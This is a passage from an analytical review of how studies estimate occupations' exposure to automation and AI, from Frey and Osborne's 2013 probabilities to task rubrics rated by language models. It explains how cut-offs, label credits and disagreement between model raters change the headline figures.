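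| Labels | Model | Austrian workers at high risk (above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Logistic regression | 45% |
| Yes or no | Linear discriminant analysis | 46% |
| Graded | Fractional regression | 12% |

The yes-or-no labels gave a distribution with two humps, and the graded labels gave a single bell-shaped one. The ranking of broad occupational groups again hardly changed, with clerical workers at the top in both cases, but the number of workers at high risk differed almost fourfold.

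Stephany and Lorenz conclude that the choice of model explains most of the disagreement between earlier forecasts, and that variation in tasks within occupations explains little. All three of their estimates use individual workers' tasks and so allow for this variation. They reason that if it lowered the estimates, the yes-or-no versions would also have been low.

"Choice of model" is a slightly misleading name for what Stephany and Lorenz changed, though, because the logistic and fractional regressions use the same S-shaped curve. The main differences are that the logistic version rounds the experts' opinions to 0 or 1 and leaves out the professions they disagreed about. Stephany and Lorenz also lowered the 75 percent requirement towards 50, which brings contested professions back in but still rounds the opinions about them. The results moved only slightly towards the graded version, so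 rounding probably matters more than leaving professions out.

They prefer the yes-or-no version because it fits the data much better on a standard statistical measure. That comparison is invalid because the two regressions predict different outcomes for different samples (541 and 995 workers). But the 12 percent isn't the true figure either. The 0.63 for accountants is the share of experts who said yes, which could be the same whether machines could do most of an accountant's work or hardly any of it.

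Even the 2013 labels that seemed clear depend on whom one asks. Frey and Osborne were confident enough to label accountants fully automatable. The Austrian experts in the survey were asked only whether accountants' tasks could be taken over to a significant degree, and more than a third still said no.

### Workers who share a job title

Arntz and colleagues had a different objection to the 47 percent: people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of them work without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople got 92 percent, but only 4 percent of them work without either.

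To allow for this, Arntz and colleagues gave each American worker in the PIAAC survey the 2013 probabilities for their occupation. The survey's occupational categories are broad, so most workers could match several probabilities, and an algorithm gave more weight to those that best fitted the worker's characteristics. They then used a regression to estimate how the probability depends on workers' tasks and other characteristics, and predicted a new probability for each person from the result.

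The two peaks in the distribution of predicted automation probabilities had moved towards the middle, and only 9 percent of American workers had a probability of at least 70 percent. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, with national figures ranging from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

Part of that movement would have happened anyway. A regression predicts the average for people with given characteristics, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. Suppose half of all occupations have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Among occupations with a lot of face-to-face contact, 30 percent are in the 0.9 group, and among the others 70 percent are. A regression that uses only face-to-face contact will predict 0.34 for the high-contact occupations and 0.66 for the others. The share of occupations above 0.7 falls from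 50 percent to zero, even if everyone in each occupation does the same work.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage later tried to isolate the effect of task variety in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017). They report that accounting for the range of tasks within occupations lowers the share of US jobs at risk from 38 to 9 percent, other things equal. If so, task variety accounts for most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent, which is hard to reconcile with what Stephany and Lorenz found. But the Austrian comparison changed the labels and kept the task data the same, while the American one changed only how much task variety it counted. Neither result rules out the other, and labels and task variety may both matter.

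Osborne and Frey doubt that tasks vary so much within an occupation. They argue that the job of a taxi driver or cashier is essentially the same everywhere, and that companies simplify work to suit new machines. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. They also criticize Arntz and colleagues for using workers' sex, education and income as predictors, because this makes an accountant's job look safer from automation the more the accountant earns.

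A later OECD study left out the demographic variables and found that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk, with another 32 percent between 50 and 70 percent probability. With a cut-off of 50 percent instead of 70, its headline figure would have been 46 percent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Frey and Osborne's figure is less sensitive to the cut-off, since only 19 percent of employment in their study has a probability between 30 and 70 percent. If the yes-or-no labels caused the probabilities to cluster at the high and low ends, they also caused this stability.

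None of these American or international estimates used new judgments about what machines can do. Arntz and colleagues took their automatability data from the 2013 probabilities, and Osborne and Frey say the OECD study relied on the same 70 labels. The headline figures differ mostly because the studies spread one small set of opinions across the workforce in different ways.

### Working backwards from jobs to tasks

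Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked what it means for a job to be 87 percent automatable. It could mean that each task is 87 percent automatable, or that 87 percent of the tasks are completely automatable and the rest not at all. To find out which tasks were at risk, they worked backwards from Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities.

They first estimated each task's share of the job from O*NET data on how often people do it. They then looked for task probabilities whose weighted average for each job was within 1 percent of the value of the job's 2013 probability. Within that limit, they made the probabilities of tasks that O*NET lists as related as close to each other as possible. They solved this as a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under a set of constraints.

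Nearly all tasks came out at 0 or 1. Brandes and Wattenhofer call this a desired side effect of the method, because people can argue more easily with a definite answer. The method tends to produce such values, and many of the job probabilities were already extreme, so the result is not independent evidence that tasks fall into two kinds.

Their results can be odd. For judges, who had a 2013 probability of 40 percent, writing decisions on cases gets a 1, researching legal issues and writing opinions on them gets a 0, and performing weddings gets 0.39.

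Frey and Osborne's labels mark whole occupations as fully automatable or not, so their 40 percent for judges is the chance that the whole occupation is automatable. If machines certainly can't do some of a judge's tasks, that chance is zero. Brandes and Wattenhofer, like many readers, instead treat the 40 percent as an average over tasks.

Brandes and Wattenhofer's method is more useful for finding suspicious scores. They left out each job in turn and predicted its probability of automation from related tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the prediction was within 20 percentage points of the 2013 figure. For compensation and benefits managers, they predicted 9 percent, compared with 96 percent in 2013, and found their own figure more believable. For supervisors of production workers, they predicted 83 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in 2013, and thought the truth was somewhere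 in between.

In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock labelled tasks instead of whole occupations, applying a rubric for "suitability for machine learning" to about 18,000 O*NET tasks. Raters scored the work on a five-point scale against statements about conditions that favor machine learning, such as well-defined inputs and outputs. They found that most occupations include some suitable tasks, but few consist entirely of them. The rubric leaves out most of robotics, so it doesn't directly contradict Frey and Osborne's 2013 labels. Still, if few occupations are suitable throughout, a rule that requires every task to be automatable should produce few 1s, and Frey and Osborne gave a 1 to more than half of the occupations they labelled.

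In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne respond to people who estimate automation by counting tasks. They point out that nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Lamplighters lost their jobs when electric streetlights came under the control of substations. A list of a lamplighter's tasks would have suggested that the job was safe. This is a good argument against treating the share of a job's tasks that can be automated as a ceiling on automation. It also applies to the 2013 labels, except to the extent that the labellers foresaw how people might reorganize the work.

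### Which obstacles gave way first

The same reappraisal provides a rough check on the order of the two waves. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected robots' perception and dexterity to improve gradually during the plateau, and creative and social intelligence to remain hard to automate until the second wave. Ten years later, they concluded that AI could replace people in many online social interactions and do creative work that recombines existing ideas. Jobs that depend on complex perception and manipulation remained "relatively safe from automation". So AI could do some of the work expected in the second wave while it still could not do much of the work expected during the plateau.

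They thought the creative and social obstacles remained. They expected people to keep the advantage in relationships that depend on meeting in person and in work that breaks with existing styles. They also doubted that making language models larger would widen the scope of automation much further. That part of the reappraisal is best read as a forecast from 2023, because AI has improved enormously since then.

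Coelli and Borland tested the scores against employment changes from 2013 to 2018 and found that the scores added nothing to older measures of how routine a job is. But even a perfect yes-or-no label would miss much of how AI affects an occupation. The 2013 scores gave application software developers a 4 percent probability of automation. By 2023 Frey and Osborne were citing an experiment in which software developers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 percent faster. The low score could still be right, because the assistant didn't do the whole job, but a yes-or-no label can't show that AI changed a job without taking it over.

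## Three-level ratings of tasks by language models

Rating single tasks by how much time AI would save can capture some of what a yes-or-no label for a whole job misses. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether AI would at least halve the time they take, with a middle answer for tasks where the saving would need extra software. Researchers still use these labels in 2026, and choices about the middle answer change the count of exposed workers by tens of millions.

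### The rubric

The instructions describe an imaginary worker of average skill who has a laptop, any tools that the task mentions, and OpenAI's most powerful language model of the time. The model can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the worker supplies it. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

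| Class | When a task belongs in it | Example from the instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human contact | Inspectors repairing faulty products | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone can halve the time | Computer scientists applying theory to create new technology | 1 |
| E2 | The model alone may not be enough, but software built on it could halve the time | Negotiating purchases or contracts | 0.5 |
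| E3 | The model could halve the time if it came with a system for reading and making images | Reading text from PDFs | 0.5 |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for all their analyses, so their four classes have only three scores. They gave the merged class half credit because firms would have to invest in tools before they saw the benefit. They also calculated each occupation's score with no credit and with full credit for this class, as lower and upper bounds.

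The bar for E2 is low, since raters only had to find it "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time a task takes. The instructions list scheduling dining reservations as an E2 example, although, according to the accompanying explanation, booking software already exists and it's unclear what a language model would add. Prescribing allergy medication is also E2, even though a doctor would still have to make the final decision.

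### Human raters and GPT-4

People and GPT-4 gave the same label to 65.6 percent of tasks. That figure is easier to judge alongside the agreement expected by chance, which Eloundou and colleagues don't report but which can be calculated from how often each rater used each label.

| Question | Same answer | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model alone halve the time (E1)? | 80.8% | 75% | 0.22 |
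| Which of the three scores fits? | 65.6% | 39% | 0.59 |
| Could AI halve the time at all (E1, E2 or E3)? | 82.1% | 50% | 0.65 |

The 80.8 percent agreement on E1 looks high mainly because both raters seldom used the label, people for 15 percent of tasks and GPT-4 for 14 percent. People gave the label to only about a third of the tasks that GPT-4 rated E1. The raters mostly agreed on whether AI could ever help with a task, but they often disagreed on whether someone would have to build software first, a judgment that changes a task's score by half a point.

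Even this agreement overstates how well the two raters confirm each other, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to make its answers better match a sample of their own labels. They noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating the same kinds of task: those that would require several people to change their habits, those where rules or norms call for human judgment, and those that existing technology already handles.

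Slightly rewording the prompt also changed GPT-4's label on 24 percent of tasks. The average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26, a bigger change than replacing GPT-4 with people, whose average was 0.29. The top quarter of occupations began at a score of 0.50 with the original wording and 0.40 with the new wording.

Labels can change even without rewording. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label on more than 20 percent of tasks. When they gave the models news reports and other context to reason from, fewer than 1.6 percent of labels changed. The context made the labels more repeatable, but repeatable labels can still be wrong.

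### How the headline figures stack cut-offs

The two best-known results are that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected, and that about 19 percent could have at least half affected. Both depend on a series of cut-offs. Each task either reaches a 50 percent time saving or doesn't, and tasks in the middle classes get half credit. If an occupation's weighted average reaches the 10 or 50 percent mark, everyone in the occupation counts toward that result, and otherwise no one does.

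Because tasks that need extra software (E2) get half credit, an occupation can miss the threshold of "at least half of their tasks" even when AI could speed up most of its tasks. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks. If a language model alone could halve the time on five of them (E1), the occupation reaches the 50 percent mark. If the model could halve the time on nine of them, but only with extra software, the occupation scores 45 percent and stays out of the 19 percent. The 10 percent mark is much easier to reach, since one E1 task or two E2 tasks are enough.

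The result is also sensitive to the size of the credit. Using the human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues found that 3 percent of workers have over half their tasks exposed if the middle ratings get no credit, and 49 percent if they get full credit. As the credit rises from none to half to full, the average occupation's score rises from 0.14 to 0.30 to 0.46, but the share of workers above the 50 percent cut-off rises by 16 percentage points in the first step and 30 in the second.

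### The credit for the middle classes

In their later study, Mouchel and colleagues call this credit δ and recalculate their main numbers for five values of it. The benchmark in the table uses the 2023 labels from GPT-4. The newer index is the version of their own scores that uses context and is calibrated to observed use. The labels are the same in every row.

| δ | Benchmark: workers above 0.5 (millions) | Benchmark: average exposure | Newer index: workers above 0.5 (millions) | Newer index: average exposure |
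|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.146 | 8.6 | 0.172 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 0.249 | 16.8 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 0.352 | 30.1 | 0.256 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 0.454 | 38.0 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 0.557 | 45.0 | 0.341 |

The benchmark's average exposure, weighted by employment, rises by about 0.10 at each step. The number of exposed workers rises by 5 million, then about 26 million, about 25 million, and 13 million.

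To see why, write an occupation's score as

score = d + δm

where d is the share of its work in E1 and m is the share in the middle classes. The score crosses 0.5 when δ reaches (0.5 − d) / m. Suppose an occupation has 15 percent of its work in E1, 75 percent in the middle classes and 10 percent in E0. At the five values of δ in the table it scores 0.15, 0.34, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.90. It crosses the cut-off when δ is 0.47, and at that moment all its workers enter the count. An occupation with few middle-class tasks hardly moves at all.

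Many real occupations resemble this example. O*NET groups occupations by how much preparation they need, and one group, which includes database administrators, graphic designers and cost estimators, typically requires a bachelor's degree. Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 put an average of 18 percent of the tasks in this group's occupations in E1 and another 67 percent in the middle classes. An occupation with those shares crosses 0.5 when δ is 0.48. With the human labels, the shares are 23 and 48 percent, and the occupation crosses 0.5 when δ is 0.56. At the conventional δ of 0.5, a typical graduate occupation is therefore close to the cutoff for being counted, above it with GPT-4's labels and below it with the human labels.

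The benchmark's 36.2 million workers at δ = 0.5 are 27.7 percent of the workforce, compared with 19 percent. The choice of raters probably also explains part of this gap, because GPT-4's labels were somewhat higher on average than the human ones.

The ratings contain no information about when anyone will build the software that tasks in the middle classes still needed, or for which tasks first, so δ does not represent time. A reader could easily picture δ rising from 0 to 1 as companies build that software, and conclude that the benchmark predicts a slow start, a wave in which 51 million workers become exposed, and then a slowdown. Neither study makes such a forecast. The wave appears because many occupations lie at a similar distance below the cut-off. This misreading is hypothetical, but Frey and Osborne's probabilities were turned into a timeline of two waves in much the same way.

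The newer index would produce a much gentler wave from the same workforce, with increases of 8, 13, 8 and 7 million. A real wave is possible, for instance if one general-purpose product supplied the missing software for thousands of tasks at once. But the case for one would need evidence about software, because the labels can't show it.

The newer index counts more exposed workers than the benchmark when δ is 0.25 or lower, and fewer when δ is 0.5 or higher. The ranking of occupations also depends on δ. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.92 when δ is 0.5 or more, but 0.54 when only E1 counts.

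Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right value of δ, because δ expresses how much a saving that isn't yet available should count. That is convincing for a measure of exposure today, but a forecaster needs to know whether the software will get built, which is a matter of fact. By 2026, people could check some of the guesses that GPT-4 made in 2023.

### Where the middle classes went

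In 2023, GPT-4 rated 41.4 percent of tasks E2 or E3. The seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used with context in 2026 gave those ratings to 12 to 24 percent of tasks. Six of the seven also rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did (13.5 percent), so the newer models weren't simply stricter.

The 2026 instructions describe a much more capable system. It can browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and spreadsheets, and carry out multi-step plans, using the worker's own passwords. E2 now covers tasks that need more than that, such as direct connections to a company's internal databases.

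The next table shows what happened to tasks in each 2023 class, after Mouchel and colleagues rounded their calibrated scores back to three levels.

| 2023 label | Number of tasks | Now E0 | Now E2 or E3 | Now E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 8,036 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| E2 or E3 | 7,641 | 41.2% | 40.8% | 18.0% |
| E1 | 2,526 | 21.2% | 43.5% | 35.3% |

Some of the 18 percent that moved up from the middle classes reflect real progress in AI. Market research analysts gather data on competitors and analyze their prices and sales. In 2023 the imaginary model couldn't look up recent facts, so the task belonged in E2 almost by definition. The 2026 system can browse, and the task now scores 1. The task of reading pleadings and motions, which judges do and which often run to more than 2,000 words, also moved from the middle to the top. The occupation score for market research analysts rose from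 0.50 to 0.89, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

The downward moves are harder to explain as changes in AI. A fifth of the tasks that GPT-4 labeled as ones where a 2023 chatbot could halve the time are now in E0, although the 2026 system can do everything the 2023 one could. They include firefighters reporting conditions over two-way radios and flight attendants announcing delays. Few people would have expected a chatbot to do these in 2023 either, so the newer labels are probably better.

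Court reporters scored 0.96 on the benchmark but 0.21 on the newer index, and the score of general pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05. The 2026 instructions assign E0 to tasks that depend mostly on being present in real time, and they base the label on whichever part of the task takes the most time. A court reporter's score can therefore fall sharply because of the rule about presence, even though transcription software hasn't become worse since 2023.

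A task also needed an average rating of at least 0.75 across the models to count as E1 in the table. If the models' ratings split between 0 and 1, the task went into the middle level even if no model had rated it as needing extra software.

The 18 percent isn't a good estimate of how much of the predicted software now exists, because the 2026 system doesn't include the specialized products that companies have built since 2023. The models, the instructions and the context also all changed together, and each affects the result. When Mouchel and colleagues kept the models and the definitions the same and only added context to the calibrated version, 136 occupations with 19.8 million workers dropped below 0.5, and none rose above it.

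Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations above 0.5 falls from 4.7 percent under the benchmark to 0.5 percent under the newer index. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. A retraining program that selected people by this cut-off would shift money towards better-paid workers if it switched to the newer index.

### Percentages for parts of tasks

A task like preparing a tax return mixes work that AI does well with work that it doesn't, and a single label has to cover all of it. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, divided 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task. A language model wrote the subtasks and estimated how much of the task's time each one takes. Three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about every subtask:

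- What percentage of the time could AI save?
- Could AI complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person?
- Does a person keep the advantage, because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment that is hard to put into words?

The time-weighted averages of the answers give three numbers for each task, A, B and C, on a scale from 0 to 100. The task's exposure is

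exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

The subtasks below follow an example that Dominski and colleagues give for tax preparers. The numbers are invented.

| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI could save | AI could complete it alone | Person keeps the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 25% | 60% | yes | no |
| Compute taxable income | 15% | 80% | yes | no |
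| Enter the data | 20% | 90% | yes | no |
| Review the return | 20% | 40% | no | no |
| Communicate with the client | 15% | 10% | no | yes |
| Authorize the return | 5% | 0% | no | yes |

AI saves 54.5 percent of the total time, completes 60 percent of the work alone, and leaves people with the advantage on 20 percent. The exposure score is (54.5 + 60 + 80) / 3, or about 65. The task would also count as exposed under the halving rule. If AI saved only 15 percent of the time on reviewing the return, the total saving would fall to 49.5 percent and the task would no longer count as exposed under the halving rule, but the exposure score would fall only from 65 to 63.

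Two of the three questions in this scheme have yes-or-no answers. The detail comes partly from splitting tasks into smaller units, because five or six yes-or-no answers with different time shares can add up to many different totals. Mouchel and colleagues also had their models split each task, but the models then had to choose one label for the whole task, which lost most of that detail.

The models rated every subtask at four stages of AI. For time savings and completion, they gave one answer for what the technology could do and another that allowed for costs, regulation and the state of a typical employer's computer systems. Dominski and colleagues used the lower of the two answers.

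| Stage | Start of wide use at work | Average exposure of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before chatbots | – | 12 |
| Chatbots | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | January 2026 | 45 |

Unlike the 2023 labels, these scores are linked to dates through the stages. Between the first and last stages, the score rose 65 points for computer programmers and 9 for dishwashers. The scale can show changes of either size without requiring a job to cross a threshold between categories.

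A cut-off brings the old problem back, though. Between chatbots and agents, average exposure rose by two-thirds, from 27 to 45. Over the same period the share of tasks scoring 50 or more went from 8 to 41 percent, about five times as many. Someone who published only the second figure would make the same ratings look like a sudden wave. (A score of 50 here isn't the halving rule, because time savings are only a third of the score.)

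The upward trend is partly built in. The prompt about time savings told the models never to lower their answers from one stage to the next, and to repeat the earlier number if a new stage added nothing useful. This is reasonable because each stage includes the abilities of the one before, but it means their answers could only rise or stay the same. The models also worked from written descriptions of each stage and didn't test any AI system, so the size of each increase is their judgment based on those descriptions.

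Dating the stages also takes judgment. Reasoning models and agents each added about 9 points. Agents followed reasoning models by 12 months if the stages are dated from wide use, but by only 8 months, from September 2024 to May 2025, if they are dated from first release. Using release dates therefore makes progress look 50% faster. Because each occupation keeps one score until the next stage begins, a flat stretch between stages isn't evidence of a plateau in AI.

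The finer scores have other weaknesses. Nobody timed the subtasks, so the time shares are one model's guesses. Some raters also give higher scores than others, although they rank tasks in much the same way. Dominski and colleagues found that rating each task as a whole produced lower and coarser scores but a similar ranking. Rating subtasks may therefore add little for someone who only wants to know which tasks are more exposed than others.

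### Tasks that the lists leave out

Raters can only rate tasks that somebody has written down, however fine the scale. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that tested how complete O*NET's task lists are. The researchers used an interview system to collect 2,726 descriptions of everyday work from 132 people in six occupations, and condensed them into 202 task statements. Another 318 workers in those occupations rated the statements for relevance and importance.

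Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing O*NET description. The researchers then checked TaskNet and O*NET against reports from workers whose interviews they hadn't used. TaskNet covered 89 percent of the tasks those workers described, and O*NET covered 79 percent.

A missing task has a weight of zero in an occupation's score, however much time workers spend on it. Suppose an occupation scores 0.48 on the tasks in its list, and the list leaves out a tenth of the work. The true score would be 0.53 if AI could halve the time on all of the missing work, and 0.43 if it could do so on none of it. The estimates from TaskNet moved in both directions, so researchers can't apply one simple correction to all the occupations they haven't studied.

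Longer task lists can also distort exposure scores. Suppose an occupation has four equally weighted tasks and only one is exposed, which gives a score of 0.25. If the exposed task is split into three more specific ones, the work hasn't changed, but three of the six tasks are now exposed and the score rises to 0.50. Weighting tasks by the time they take prevents this, but the 2023 weights don't account for time.

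TaskNet covers only six occupations, and its list still missed 11 percent of what the workers described. But the 21 percent gap in O*NET suggests that some of the disagreement over whether to rate a task 0.5 or 1 matters less than it seems.

### Four categories from the US government

Some official categories are coarser than the 2023 labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agency combined five existing sources. Three compare AI's abilities with what jobs require, and two use records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The very high category contains 206 detailed occupations.

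The categories are relative. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that it doesn't imply a high level in absolute terms. If AI became twice as useful in every job, each occupation would stay in its category. The categories can therefore show some occupations overtaking others, but not an increase shared by all of them, however large. A table of these categories that looked the same year after year wouldn't show whether AI had stalled.

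The sources are also old for a measure published in August 2026. The three that estimate theoretical exposure assume AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, before reasoning models and agents. Most of the five sources consider only language, not images or video. They also treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts, so they miss cases where one slow step delays everything else.

The agency says that a category isn't a forecast of adoption, productivity or the replacement of workers, and its employment projections support this. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but TechInformed reports that the agency expects customer service to lose 141,800 jobs by 2035, a fall of 5 percent, and web development jobs to grow by nearly 4 percent.

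## Disagreement between the models that do the rating

Language models produced several of the scores behind the government's four categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude as raters, alongside human experts. Each rated a different set of questions, so we can't tell from the list whether the models would agree on the same question.

### One rubric, several models

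In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rubric and identical O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and the lowest agreement between models was 57 percent.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. According to Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026), most of the disagreement concerned supervisors, managers and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

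Accounts of the study disagree about what its best-known range, 14 to 51 percent, measures. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin calls it the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern calls it the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, and gives 3 to 51 percent as the share of occupations at high risk. Northwestern's reading fits the paper better, because 51 divided by 14 is 3.6, the paper's ratio for average exposure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also gives 0.14 to 0.51 as the range of averages. The averages therefore differ 3.6-fold, and the share of occupations rated highly exposed differs about 17-fold.

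Yin also told Northwestern that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". That is hard to reconcile with a paper she wrote with Burhan Ogut two months later, *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026). It compared the scores of the same three models and GPT-4 across 682 occupations and found correlations between models of 0.88 to 0.93. Even with correlations that high, the models can disagree widely about accountants or chief executives, because every rater puts office work far above roofing. But they broadly agree on the ranking of occupations and disagree mainly on how high the scores should be.

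### Where the line between two classes falls

Ogut and Yin also estimated what kind of mistake each model makes. Their statistical method infers each task's most likely true class and each model's error rates from the pattern of all four models' labels.

Claude recognized 99 percent of the E1 tasks, where a language model alone halves the time, but it also put most of the E2 tasks, which need extra software, in E1. Gemini recognized 99 percent of the unexposed tasks in E0, but it also put 35 percent of the E2 tasks there. GPT-4 was the best at recognizing E2 tasks, at 84 percent. The "true" classes are inferred only from the four models' combined ratings, so a mistake that all four make would count as the truth.

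Raters can easily draw the line between E1 and E2 in different places. If an accountant has to paste a ledger into a chat window before the model can check it, one rater may decide that the model alone is enough (E1), while another may decide that the task needs software connected to the accounts (E2).

The example below shows how this affects the score of an occupation with the average shares that human raters gave to graduate jobs in 2023, which were 23 percent of tasks in E1 and 48 percent in the middle classes. The 35 percent is Gemini's estimated error rate. The 60 percent is an assumption, because Ogut and Yin say only that Claude moves most of these tasks.

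| Rater | E1 | Middle classes | E0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original labels | 23% | 48% | 29% | 0.47 |
| Moves 60% of the middle tasks to E1 | 52% | 19% | 29% | 0.61 |
| Moves 35% of the middle tasks to E0 | 23% | 31% | 46% | 0.39 |

A much smaller shift is enough to change the headline count of exposed occupations. Suppose 100 occupations have scores spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.50, and each has 48 percent of its tasks in the middle classes. A rater that moves one in eight of those tasks to E1 changes only 6 percent of all labels and adds 0.03 to each score, but 30 occupations cross the 0.5 cut-off. If the rater moves one in four, 60 cross. Someone who compared the counts before and after, without knowing that the rater had changed, would think exposure had risen sharply.

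### Why more workers don't cancel the error

Economists use exposure scores to test whether jobs changed more in exposed occupations than in others. Yin and colleagues made this comparison, called difference-in-differences, with each model's scores in turn. In the data on individual workers, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. In the data on counties, the estimated effect changed from significantly negative to positive, depending on which model did the rating. Yin's later description of the positive estimate as predicting "employment gains" is too strong, because that estimate was statistically insignificant, but a reader would still draw different conclusions from the two results.

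Differences in scale alone can produce some of a gap like this. A regression estimates the effect per unit of exposure, so if one rater's scores are all half as large as another's, its estimated effect is twice as large. Ogut and Yin put the four models' scores on a common scale before relating them to employment in a survey of 8.9 million worker records. All four estimates were negative, and the largest was 1.3 times the smallest. The spread was eleven-fold only when they added an index built from the text of patents, which hardly correlates with the others. The agreement among the four models doesn't show that AI reduced employment, because the combined estimate was close to zero when they left out the pandemic years.

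Putting scores on a common scale can't correct errors that vary with the type of job. Classical measurement error is unrelated to the true value and to anything else about the job. It pulls the estimated effect towards zero but doesn't reverse its sign in a large sample. Yin and colleagues describe the models' errors as non-classical. Claude tends to give supervisors high scores and Gemini tends to give them low ones, so each model's errors depend on the type of work.

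A larger sample of workers doesn't remove errors like these. The 8.9 million records that Ogut and Yin used cover only 379 occupations, and everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so a model that misrates accountants misrates every accountant in the data. Adding occupations doesn't help much either if the model makes the same mistake about all supervisory jobs.

If two models rate one occupation differently, the estimated relationship between AI exposure and employment growth can change sign, even with the same employment data. In a hypothetical labor market with three equally large occupations, employment falls by 3 percent among supervisors for reasons unrelated to AI, rises by 2 percent among analysts and doesn't change among cooks. Both models score analysts above 0.5 and cooks below it, but they disagree about supervisors. If supervisors score above 0.5, exposed employment falls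 by 0.5 percent on average and unexposed employment is flat. If they score below 0.5, exposed employment rises by 2 percent and unexposed employment falls by 1.5 percent.

### Using nine raters

One remedy is to use several raters and treat their disagreement as part of the uncertainty. Henseke, Davies and colleagues did this for Britain in *Nine Raters, One Index*, using nine models from three developers.

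The researchers started from a survey that asks British workers how important each of up to 44 activities is in their job. They paired the 44 activities with 25 groups of occupations and had every model rate all 1,100 combinations. The rubric resembled the 2023 one but set the threshold at a 25 percent time saving instead of 50 percent. Each model gave a probability to every class instead of choosing one, so a combination rated 30 percent E0, 40 percent E1 and 30 percent E2 scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The researchers then averaged the scores for each worker, weighting activities by the importance the worker had given them.

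The models' scores still differed widely in level when they rated with probabilities, even though probabilities should soften the threshold problem by letting a model split its rating between two classes. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The rankings were much more similar, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.74 to 0.92.

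Henseke and colleagues describe a model's rating as a sum:

rating = true exposure + bias shared by all models + the model's own bias + random error

Rerunning the same model with a different random seed barely changed the ranking, so the random error was small. Comparing models reveals their individual biases, and versions from one developer differed as much as models from different developers. A panel with one model from each company could therefore understate the disagreement. However, comparing models cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

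The researchers' first step in handling the rest was to replace scores with percentile ranks, which discards the disagreement about level. They then estimated each result nine times, once per rater, and combined the estimates with a formula of the kind that Donald Rubin developed for missing data. In its standard form, with nine raters:

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance between the raters' estimates

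Adding data shrinks the sampling variance but not necessarily the variance between raters. In a comparison of pay, disagreement between raters made up about a twentieth of the total variance, so the standard error was only about 3 percent larger than sampling alone would give. In a comparison of online job advertisements, disagreement made up 92 percent of the variance, and the standard error was about 3.5 times as large as sampling alone would give.

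The job advertisement results show that using a single rater can hide disagreement between models. After Henseke and colleagues controlled for how easily people can do each job from home, seven of the nine models gave significant positive effects and two gave small negative ones. The combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. A study using one of these models, chosen at random, would have had a seven in nine chance of reporting a significant positive effect.

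Percentile ranks are a good remedy for regressions but less useful for headline counts. A ministry can't use them to count exposed workers, since half of all jobs are always above the median. For that count, this panel supports only the whole range of estimates, from almost none to 38 percent. Because the nine models weren't a random sample of possible raters, the combined standard error is a practical summary rather than an exact statement of probability.

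### What averaging leaves in

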